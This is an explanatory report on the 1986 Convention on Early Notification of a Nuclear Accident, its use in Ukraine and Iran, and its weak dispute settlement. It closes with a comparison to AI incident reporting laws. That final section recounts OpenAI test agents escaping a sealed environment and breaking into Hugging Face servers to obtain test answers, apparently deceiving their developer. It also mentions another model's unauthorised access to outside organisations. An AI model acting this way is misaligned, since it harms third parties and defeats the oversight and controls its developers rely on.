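Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, crossed the front line with a team on 1 September 2022 and left some of its members at the Zaporizhzhia plant. The agency has kept staff there ever since. In January 2023, at Ukraine's request, it posted teams to Chernobyl and the country's other three nuclear power stations, 11 or 12 people in all at any one time. The Convention has no provision for such postings. At Zaporizhzhia they depend on Russian permission, because Russian troops control the gates.

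IAEA staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant collected information that other governments would otherwise have had to get from Kyiv or Moscow. In November 2022 they found that a Russian contractor was altering the protection of the spent fuel store without the Ukrainian regulator's approval. In January 2023 they learned that about a third of the plant's operating staff had left since the war began. They also measured the falling level of the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water, long before an explosion destroyed its dam in June 2023.

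Ukraine has jurisdiction over the plant's reactors but now relies on the IAEA's reports about them, much as Slovakia does. In its report for 2024, the Ukrainian regulator wrote that it could not properly investigate events at the plant because these limited reports were its only source, according to UNN's *Ukraine does not have complete information about the situation*.

The IAEA's staff cannot move freely. In September 2024 the agency's General Conference called on Russia to give them "unrestricted and timely access" and to share information openly (IAEA, 2025). The staff also do not say who is responsible for an attack. This keeps both governments willing to host them, but it leaves people to choose between Kyiv's account and Moscow's.

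Some Ukrainians think this caution amounts to complicity. The National Commission for Radiation Protection of Ukraine accused the IAEA of breaching the Convention by regularly reporting that there was no danger, despite the bombing and the occupation. The legal charge is weak, because Article 4 requires the agency to pass messages on but doesn't specify how it should describe the danger. The agency has not been especially reassuring either. In March 2022 Grossi set out seven conditions for safety in a war zone, including intact buildings, a secure power supply and reliable communication, and a year later he wrote that every one had been compromised. The commission does have a point about headlines, though, because radiation levels at a plant can be normal until something breaks.

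### The drone at Chernobyl

At about 1.50 a.m. on 14 February 2025, IAEA staff at Chernobyl heard an explosion. A drone had hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch that covers the wreck of reactor 4, and set its roof on fire. The agency announced the strike within hours and reported in its first statement that radiation levels inside and outside the arch were normal and stable. In 1986 the Soviet government took 68 hours to announce the accident at the same reactor, and gave no radiation readings when it did.

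Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed a Russian drone with an explosive warhead. The Kremlin denied it and suggested that Ukraine had staged the strike. The agency did not name an attacker, but other governments could decide on protective measures, such as keeping cattle indoors, without knowing who was responsible.

The insulation in Chernobyl's protective arch smouldered for weeks. In December 2025 the IAEA reported that the arch could no longer do its main job of containing radioactive material, although its frame had survived. There was still no release. The first statement had been correct about radiation, but it was issued too early to cover the full damage to the building.

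### Zaporizhzhia in 2026

At 5.28 a.m. on 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its only remaining outside power line and had to fall back on diesel generators for the 28th time since the invasion. The IAEA published the time, the number of generators running and an estimate that the fuel left would last "more than ten days", details that World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported two days later. The agency then negotiated a ninth local ceasefire, and engineers reconnected the plant at 8.22 p.m. on 5 December, after ten days and 15 hours, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

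Russia and Ukraine routinely accuse each other of military activity that endangers the Zaporizhzhia plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). In September Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, told Grossi that Ukrainian drones and artillery had carried out more than 750 attacks at the plant and in the neighbouring town since late April, killing 20 people, nine of them plant employees. These are Rosatom's figures, reported in Teslova's *Rosatom chief, UN nuclear watchdog director general discuss Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's safety* (2026). Likhachev also complained of strikes on lorries bringing diesel to the plant.

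On 9 November a drone killed an electrician at the Zaporizhzhia plant on the way to work. *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026) reports that Rosatom blamed Ukraine, while the IAEA confirmed the death but named no attacker. Of the three staff deaths in the IAEA's record since 29 October, one rests only on allegations by Russian officials, a distinction missing from Rosatom's press releases.

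### What Iran told its neighbours

Iran is a party to the Convention, and its reactor at Bushehr is on the Gulf coast, less than 300 kilometres from Kuwait City. A radioactive cloud moving at 5 metres a second would cover that distance in about 16 hours.

| Attack | What other states heard | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025, Natanz | The site was hit and radiation was not elevated (same day) | Iran's regulator, through the IAEA |
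| 22 June 2025, Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan | No increase outside the sites (same day) | Iran's regulator, through the IAEA |
| Early March 2026, various targets | No increase in countries bordering Iran (2 March) | Neighbours' monitoring networks; Iran's regulator did not answer |
| 21 March 2026, Natanz | No increase outside the site (same day) | A notice to the IAEA |
| 21 March 2026, near Dimona in Israel | Nothing abnormal (same day) | States in the region |
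| 4 April 2026, near Bushehr | One worker dead, a building affected, no increase in radiation (same day) | Mostly Iran, through the IAEA |

Iran quickly reported the June 2025 attack on its nuclear sites. According to the IAEA's *Statement on the Situation in Iran*, the Iranian regulator confirmed on the first morning that Natanz, the country's main uranium enrichment site, had been hit and that Esfahan and Fordow had not. The attack reached Esfahan later that day and damaged four buildings, but the regulator was still right to send its earlier message. Grossi briefed the IAEA's Board that morning and the UN Security Council the same day.

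The IAEA's early reports on radiation were second-hand because its inspectors, though in Iran, could not visit the bombed sites. Shafaq News' *IAEA* (2025) reports that Iran first announced there was no contamination at Natanz, and that the agency agreed after reviewing Iran's technical data. The IAEA did report contamination inside the enrichment plant, mainly from uranium compounds that are chemically toxic and dangerous to inhale, but said none had spread beyond it. It corrected its account of the damage as satellite pictures came in. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025), from 19 June, adds that the bombs had probably reached the underground halls at Natanz as well.

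Independent evidence came on 27 June, after the ceasefire, when the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025) reported normal radiation levels in the Gulf. Grossi noted that a monitoring network of 48 countries would have detected a large release from a damaged power reactor. The network could therefore rule out a disaster at Bushehr, which had not been bombed. It could not have confirmed that a few kilograms of uranium had stayed inside a building at Natanz, but neighbouring states did not need that information.

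After that war Iran's parliament suspended all co-operation with the IAEA, and the two sides signed an agreement in September to restart inspections, according to The National (2026). Attacks resumed in 2026. On 2 March, according to the IAEA (2026), Grossi told the Board that the emergency centre had tried to reach the Iranian regulator but had received "no response so far", and he called this channel of communication indispensable. He said that he could not rule out a release that would require evacuating areas as large as major cities. He could tell other governments only that their own instruments showed nothing unusual, which the Dutch regulator, ANVS (2026), relayed to its public.

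Iran's silence may not have been deliberate, because the war had disrupted communications. Iran was reporting again by the time of the strikes around Bushehr. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* lists four incidents there by 4 April, including a strike on 18 March that destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor. In July Grossi said that the agency had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026). The two accounts are consistent only if a strike 350 metres from the reactor does not count as a direct attack on the plant.

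In the Israeli case of 21 March, International SOS's *IAEA monitoring recent developments at nuclear-related sites, no abnormal radiation levels detected* (2026) records that the IAEA had no indication of damage to the Dimona reactor and relied on readings from other states in the region. Article 1 covers the reactor, like any other. Israel may have had nothing to report, but neighbouring governments had to rely on their own monitors to judge that.

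### The treaty, the staff or the publicity

In June 2022 Grossi told a meeting of national authorities that everything the IAEA had done to assist Ukraine and inform the world had gone through the framework built on the two 1986 treaties, as Jayarajan (2022) reported for the agency. Grossi heads the organisation that runs the framework, so he has an interest in crediting it, but he is right about the communication channels. Ukraine's regulator knew on the first morning of the invasion whom to contact and on what system, and readings from Iran's neighbours in the Gulf reached Vienna over a network the agency had built for such emergencies.

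The legal duty to notify explains much less. It probably never applied, since no attack made a significant cross-border release likely, and the messages were sent anyway. It also stayed the same while the flow of information rose and fell. Iran was bound by the Convention both in June 2025, when its regulator answered within hours, and in March 2026, when it did not answer. Russia was bound in 2019, when it told the IAEA that the Convention did not cover the Nyonoksa explosion.

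The governments' interests explain the pattern better. By reporting to the IAEA, Ukraine and Iran put the attacks on record, and normal radiation readings kept their people from panicking. Russia likewise reports Ukrainian drones at Zaporizhzhia to put those attacks on record, as Ukraine does with Russian drones elsewhere. Iran has been far less forthcoming about where its enriched uranium is, and in June 2026 Grossi called communication with Tehran "broken", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites*. One likely reason for Iran's reticence is that disclosing the location would help attackers choose their next targets.

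However, governments cannot publish facts they do not have, and the two sides' accounts may conflict. The IAEA's staff matter most in these cases. At Zaporizhzhia they are the only source that both sides let in and neither controls completely, and at Chernobyl in 2025 they heard the explosion themselves. In Iran, the agency had nobody at the bombed sites, so it had to repeat what the regulator told it or rely on radiation monitors across the border.

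Almost all of these messages contained reassuring news about radiation. The main exception was Ukraine's reading from Chernobyl in February 2022. If a shell broke open a spent fuel pool at Zaporizhzhia, Kyiv and Moscow would probably both announce it within the hour, each blaming the other. A cloud moving at 5 metres a second would take most of a day to reach Moldova, some 350 kilometres to the west. By then Moldova would need the Article 5 data on how much radioactive material had escaped, in what form and at what height. Russia would hold most of those figures, and the agency's staff could check them only if they were still at the plant and Russian soldiers let them near the pool.

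## What happens when a state does not notify

If Russia withheld data on a release from Zaporizhzhia, Moldova could request consultations under Article 11 of the Convention. If talks did not settle the dispute within a year, the article would normally let Moldova take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. But Russia has opted out of that part of the article, so Moldova could do neither without Russia's agreement.

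### A year of talks, then perhaps a court

Article 11 covers disputes about what the Convention means and how to apply it. The two sides must first consult and try to settle the dispute by any peaceful means they both accept. If two states still disagree a year after one of them asked for consultations, either may take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). If they choose arbitration but cannot agree within six months on how to organize it, either may ask the President of the ICJ or the UN Secretary-General to appoint the arbitrators.

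A government that complains on the day of the accident must wait a year before going to court, and perhaps a year and a half for arbitrators. By the end of the first year, the iodine-131 released will have gone through 45 half-lives, and almost none will remain. The procedure might later establish who was at fault, but it is too slow to obtain data from a reluctant government while the radioactive cloud is moving.

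The right to go to court covers only disputes between states. If a state thinks the IAEA itself has breached the Convention, as Ukraine's radiation protection commission does, it can consult the agency but cannot take it to court.

No state appears to have taken a dispute under the Convention to arbitration or the ICJ, or even to have made the formal request for consultations that starts the one-year period for settling a dispute. After the ruthenium release, European regulators simply asked their Russian counterpart for measurements from Mayak, and it did not agree to the request.

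### The states that opted out

Under Article 11(3), a state may declare when it signs or joins the Convention that it rejects arbitration, the ICJ or both. Of the 132 states in the Convention, 37 have opted out, by a count of the declarations reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database. Iraq opted out only in part, by refusing arbitrators appointed by the President of the ICJ or the UN Secretary-General.

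Among the 31 countries that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists as having a working nuclear power station, 14 have opted out.

| Countries | Opted out | Not opted out |
|---|---|---|
| With nuclear power stations | Argentina, Belarus, China, France, India, Iran, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, South Africa, Spain, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United States | Armenia, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Finland, Hungary, Japan, Mexico, Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
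| With nuclear weapons | China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States | United Kingdom |

The 14 countries operate more than two-thirds of the world's power reactors. North Korea, the ninth state with nuclear weapons, also rejected both procedures when it signed the convention, but it never ratified it.

A state that opts out of compulsory dispute settlement cannot be sued under the Convention and cannot sue others. South Korea could have taken Japan to court over its 2011 discharge of radioactive water, but China, which had opted out, could not. If 95 states accept compulsory settlement, only about half of all possible pairs of states in the Convention can take each other to court.

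Some governments later dropped their declarations. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and Convention on Assistance* (1997) marks those of Bulgaria, Hungary and Mongolia as withdrawn. It still lists Poland's, which no longer appears in the 2002 document of the same title. All four countries had been Soviet allies in 1986. The large nuclear powers have kept their declarations, including China, which notified the IAEA of its refusal on the day it signed.

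Of the 16 states that the Dutch list shows as joining since 2015, only Namibia and Uzbekistan have opted out of the convention's binding dispute procedures. Uzbekistan's declaration, from May 2025, matters more because the country has ordered its first nuclear power station from Rosatom. Its neighbour Kyrgyzstan joined a few months later without any declaration, but it still could not take Uzbekistan to court because Uzbekistan has opted out.

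### No inspectors and no complaints body

An opt-out matters more because the Convention gives no one else a right to investigate a government that does not notify, whether by entering a plant, taking samples or questioning its staff. It has no committee to hear complaints, and the parties do not file reports on how they have applied it. National authorities meet in Vienna about every two years, but mostly to discuss practical arrangements such as exercises and message forms.

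The Convention sets no penalties for failing to notify. Under general treaty law, a state specially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state responsible. That ordinary remedy would be absurd here, because a government that stopped reporting its own accidents to Russia would endanger Russians who had nothing to do with their government's failure to report.

A complaints committee is perhaps the most realistic of the parts that the 1986 Convention lacks. The 1991 Espoo Convention, which requires states to assess the cross-border environmental effects of large projects and consult their neighbours, has one. Its committee accepts a complaint from one member about another without the accused state's consent. Lithuania complained about the nuclear station that Belarus was building at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, and in 2019 the members found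 that Belarus had broken the rules. Lithuania got a public finding against a government that it could not have sued under the 1986 Convention, but Belarus still started the first reactor in 2020.

### Peer review and its limits

Governments took a different approach in 1994, when they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which aims to prevent accidents and covers only civil nuclear power stations on land. It would not have covered the Los Barrios steelworks, Mayak or the missile test at Nyonoksa. Its preamble, which *Nuclear Safety* (2019) reproduces, leaves responsibility with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant.

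At least every three years, each member writes a report on its own safety arrangements, the others send questions, and groups of countries discuss the answers. The groups mix countries from different regions, with and without nuclear power. The discussions are confidential, though the members publish a summary of the meeting.

| Question | Early notification | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|
| Do members file regular reports? | No | Yes |
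| Do they question one another at meetings? | No | Yes, in confidence |
| Do inspectors have a right of entry? | No | No |
| Does a committee hear complaints? | No | No |
| Are there penalties? | No | No |
| Can one member take another to court? | After a year, unless either has opted out | Only if both agree |

On paper the older treaty is the stricter one, since it at least offers a court.

Norbert Pelzer, a German nuclear lawyer, defends peer review in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2006 volume. He describes critics who say that members of a club do not hurt one another and that the treaty is a "toothless tiger". He answers that officials dislike criticism from their equals even behind closed doors, especially when a country that opposes nuclear power is in the same group. He also thinks the slow approach lets a weak regulator improve without losing face. Mikuláš Turner says in *The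 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2024) that self-assessment and peer review together identify what needs improving, which is plausible, though he manages Slovakia's part in the process.

Japan is the hardest case for this defence. The treaty requires members to effectively separate their regulator from bodies that promote nuclear power, but Japan's regulator, NISA, was part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan went through four review meetings between 1999 and 2008 without changing this. It created an independent regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima meltdowns.

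Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria were all members of the safety treaty, and peer review may have helped to identify the problems with their old Soviet-designed reactors. But they agreed to close the reactors because the European Union made it a condition of joining.

The review process is also under strain. Because of the pandemic, members merged the 2020 review meeting with the 2023 one, leaving a six-year gap between meetings. In September 2024 they met to discuss changes to the guidelines. Anna Bradford of the IAEA explained that the changes were being considered because the growing membership makes the reviews harder to organise.

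Peer review might have helped with preparation, though it could not speed up a warning that has to go out within hours. If other governments had asked Japan before 2011 which office would run a nuclear emergency and whether it was on the Convention's contact list, they would probably have learned that it was not.

### The duty to warn under customary law

States may also owe a warning under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In the leading case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned approaching ships. It relied on "elementary considerations of humanity" and on every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory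 to be used against the rights of other states.

The Corfu Channel judgment fits a concealed nuclear accident well. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines in the strait, because the evidence was in Albania. The ICJ therefore accepted inferences from the circumstances, such as Albania's close watch on the strait. The case for a release at Mayak also rests on circumstantial evidence. The ICJ held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, so a government can owe a warning about a danger that somebody else created. On 27 June 1986, two months after Chernobyl, the ICJ criticised the United States on similar grounds for giving no warning of mines off Nicaragua.

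Later texts extend the duty to environmental harm. Principle 18 of the non-binding Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, calls on states to notify others immediately of emergencies likely to have sudden harmful effects on their environment. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, completed articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify states likely to be affected "without delay" and give them all relevant and available information. States have not turned the articles into a treaty, but most international lawyers would now accept a customary duty of this kind.

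This duty is broader than the Convention's. It binds the 61 UN members that have not joined, and it is not limited to a list of facilities, so it could apply to an accident with a nuclear weapon. But the Commission's articles cover only "significant" harm, which the commentary explains as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. They let a state withhold data vital to its national security but, on a natural reading, not the fact that there is an emergency.

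The weakness is again that the ICJ can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that accepts it in general. Even a successful claimant might not win much. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising pulp mills on their shared river, but it held that this finding was itself a sufficient remedy for the failure and awarded no money.

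### Why no state sued over Chernobyl

No government brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, although some Western governments kept the option open and several compensated their own farmers. The simplest explanation is that no court had jurisdiction. The Soviet Union did not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, was not a party to either of the international treaties on nuclear liability, and opted out of compulsory dispute settlement when it joined the Convention in December 1986. The Convention would not have applied to the April accident anyway.

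The law was also uncertain. Pelzer finds it "most difficult" to identify a Soviet obligation to inform other countries in 1986. He considers the principle of good neighbourliness too vague to create a right to notification, and says the same of the principle behind the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, which held Canada responsible for fumes that had damaged farms in the United States. The Soviet Union was a party to a 1979 convention on air pollution, but the convention might not cover radioactivity, and a footnote to it excludes any rule on state liability for damage.

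Corfu Channel offers a better basis for a claim than any of these, and under it the Soviet position looks weak from 28 April onwards, when the Politburo heard that the cloud had reached Vilnius. But a claimant would also have had to separate the damage caused by the silence from the damage caused by the fallout. Sweden could hardly have done so, because a warning would have prevented little of its dose. Poland had the best claim, because earlier tablets would have helped children there, but it was a Soviet ally.

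Britain, West Germany, Austria, Denmark and Norway did not sue the Soviet Union over Chernobyl because no court could hear the case. Lawyers often add that Western governments feared setting a precedent that would make them liable for accidents at their own reactors. This fear probably influenced Britain and West Germany, but Austria, Denmark and Norway had no nuclear power stations.

Countries with large losses from Chernobyl received no compensation, but Canada had received money for an earlier Soviet accident that a treaty covered. In January 1978 the satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Cameron notes that the debris injured no Canadians and did no measurable damage to the environment, but Canada had to pay for the search. A 1972 treaty makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. Canada claimed about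 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

For nuclear plants, the existing treaties place liability on the operator, again without proof of fault. Suttenberg (2016) considers them workable for cross-border damage below about 1 billion dollars and increasingly untenable above that. He argues that general international law could probably fill the gap, but with many uncertainties. The revised treaties cover preventive measures, so a neighbouring country might recover what it spent on iodine tablets, but they add no liability for failing to notify.

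### Does the duty bind only the willing?

Pelzer criticises the Convention for creating "obligations for the willing only", who would probably have warned their neighbours anyway. He argues that even if the Convention had been in force in 1986, the Soviet Union could have kept silent without breaching it, because the state where the accident happens applies the tests in Article 1.

From Algeciras to Bushehr, it is hard to find a message that a government sent because it accepted that Article 2 required it to. Japan reported three meltdowns under the convention's voluntary article, Ukraine reported events that did not qualify, and Russia reported neither of its disputed cases.

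The second part of Pelzer's argument goes too far. Article 1 applies if a release "could be" significant for another state, whatever the government concerned thinks, and states must apply treaties in good faith. Arbitrators could have reviewed the Soviet judgement, and it is hard to imagine them accepting it from a government that had evacuated a town and knew the cloud had travelled hundreds of kilometres. But Pelzer is right about the practical result, because the Soviet opt-out would have kept the case from reaching arbitrators.

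The criticism also does not account for governments that are willing to notify but unprepared, which may be the largest group. NISA left Fukushima Daiichi off its first form, and Spain's duty officers did not know that their own inspector was looking into a caesium leak. Penalties would not have made either message arrive sooner, but contact points, common forms and exercises help such governments.

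### Would a stricter treaty have had fewer members?

Pelzer also gives the main defence of the Convention, that it contains what was achievable in 1986, during the Cold War. He adds that treaties tend to be vaguer when more states negotiate them, and that even a vague treaty improved on customary law, which was vaguer. He quotes Alec Baer, who chaired the talks on a later nuclear waste treaty, as warning that states are more likely to ignore a complex and strict law.

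The opt-outs support this view. Article 11 offers a slow procedure that no state seems to have used, yet the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all refused it. They would be very unlikely to have accepted inspectors. Even on these mild terms, membership grew slowly, from 76 parties at the end of 1996 to 87 in 2002 and 136 now. The Vienna Convention on nuclear liability, which can cost a member's operators a lot of money, had 48 parties in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Experts who considered strengthening the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material in 2001 ruled out reporting duties, peer review and compulsory international oversight from the start.

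But strict treaties can also have many members. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors into chemical factories and has 193 member states. Pelzer doubted in 2006 that EU governments would give up their discretion over nuclear safety, but three years later they adopted a binding directive on it, and after Fukushima they added regular peer reviews.

The drafters could also have included a right of inspection or a complaints committee and let states opt out of it, as they did with the ICJ. Ninety-five states have accepted compulsory dispute settlement, so many of them would probably have accepted one of these too. Countries such as Sweden, Japan and Canada would then have had stronger duties to one another, while the position of Russia and the United States would have been much the same.

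### What silence costs

Defenders of the Convention also argue that foreign monitoring stations will detect any large release, so a government that keeps quiet adds embarrassment to the accident. This was true in 1986, when the Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident on the day that Swedish scientists traced it. It is less true of smaller or more remote releases. Russia has never accepted that the ruthenium came from Mayak, and the instruments nearest to Nyonoksa stopped transmitting after the explosion.

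The consequences of being caught can also be minor. On 11 December 2017, three weeks after Russia's weather service confirmed high ruthenium readings in the southern Urals, Egypt gave Rosatom the final go-ahead to build four reactors at El Dabaa. In September 2018 Uzbekistan signed an agreement with Russia for a nuclear power station. The ruthenium cloud had not reached either country at a level that mattered, and both presumably cared more about price, financing and fuel supply.

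Detection by foreign stations also comes too late to replace a warning, because a filter cannot collect radioactive material until the material has arrived.

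## AI incidents: who must be told today

No treaty requires a government to warn other countries about an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. The reporting laws of December 2026 apply to companies. A developer must report certain events to a regulator in a place where it does business, but that regulator seldom has to tell anyone abroad. Spain had the opposite problem in 1998, when a treaty bound the government but no rule required the Acerinox steelworks to notify it.

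In July 2025 only China and the European Union required reports of incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are classed as posing "systemic risk" under the Act. Their developers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. They must do this "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since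 August 2026.

That time limit is about as vague as the Convention's "forthwith", but a code of practice from July 2025 adds numbers. Signing the code is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The deadline for the first report depends on what happened:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model
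- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The reporting deadline usually runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Convention similarly separates notification from follow-up information, but it sets no numerical deadlines.

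The rules are less clear about which incidents count. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* discusses the four outcomes that make an incident serious under the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack is not on that list in its own right, and only the code mentions it. A company whose model breaks into a computer system without doing much damage can therefore argue that it does not have to report the incident, much as a government can argue that a release lacks "radiological safety significance".

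The other duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, and the report goes to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* gives August 2026 as the duty's starting date. But the EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 has little to apply to yet.

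Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the same ceiling applies to general-purpose models. The Commission has also tried to make reporting less embarrassing by stating on its form for general-purpose models that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

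### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model without permission, and a person is injured or killed as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
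- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. New York's law applies from 1 January 2027.

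| Law | Applies from | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation |
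| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Californian AI developers normally have 15 days to report an emergency, whereas American reactor operators have 15 minutes to classify one. A 15-day deadline suits a regulator who wants to learn from incidents, but it would be of little use to a foreign government trying to protect its hospitals from an AI system that was still active.

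### What other countries are owed

None of these laws requires a government to warn a foreign country or, in the EU's case, a country outside the Union. SB 53 lets California's emergency office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the list does not include foreign governments. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them.

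Companies, rather than governments, report AI incidents across borders. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers its models in the EU, so an American company must report directly to a European regulator. This works for the EU because its market is too large for AI companies to leave. A government with a small market, or without a reporting law, has to rely on the news.

The closest existing equivalent to the Convention is the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, a cybersecurity law that was not written with AI incidents in mind. Hospitals, power companies and other important organisations must warn their national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and say whether it could have effects across a border. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the authority must inform the others without undue delay. Belgium would have to tell the Netherlands, for example,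 if an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) attacked a hospital group with sites in both countries. But the process usually starts with a report from the victim, who may not know that an AI system was responsible, let alone whose it was.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The agents got out and, to obtain the answers to the test, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

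| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 7 to 13 July | The period that OpenAI later defines as the incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
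| By 8 September | OpenAI has filed a report with the EU's AI Office |
| By 14 October | The AI Office has asked OpenAI for more information |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, gave the first public warning. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement agencies. It advised its users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face was in roughly the position of the Swedish authorities at midday on 28 April 1986, because it had measured the damage but was still looking for the source.

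Five days later, OpenAI supplied the missing fact. According to OpenAI (2026), its own security team had also noticed the activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact. OpenAI also notified the maker of a program with a previously unknown flaw that the agents had exploited, and the owners of other online services where agents had used accounts that were not their own. In its announcement, including updates through the end of July, OpenAI names companies and outside advisers but no government. Combs (2026) reported on 23 July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment.

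OpenAI's technical report made the alert of 27 June public two months later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Probably no law required OpenAI to tell anyone at that stage. Acerinox, too, kept its furnace running for three days after a detector went off. In both cases, the people on duty seem to have thought the problem was minor and internal.

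### Whether OpenAI had to report

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident under the American state laws, of which only California's was then in force. Three of the four kinds of incident that law covers require actual harm of a kind nobody suffered here, which leaves deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke this behaviour, but they doubt that the break-in showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", given the limited damage. Settling the question would require details that only a report would supply.

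In Europe, OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the source of that account, argues that the AI Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is more doubtful that the Act required the report, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

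OpenAI was probably right to report. It had signed the code, which lists cyberattacks, and a report costs little compared with a fine of 3% of turnover. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also been released. The case for reporting would have been much weaker if only the unreleased model had been involved, because the Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so the five-day limit would have expired on 26 July at the latest. It had filed a report by early September, but that does not show whether it met the limit.

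The company made the first judgement on whether to file, just as the state where an accident happens does under the Convention. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

The AI Office can demand documents, a power that the IAEA lacks. European nuclear regulators could likewise only ask when they wanted measurements from Mayak. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both of them formal requests. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

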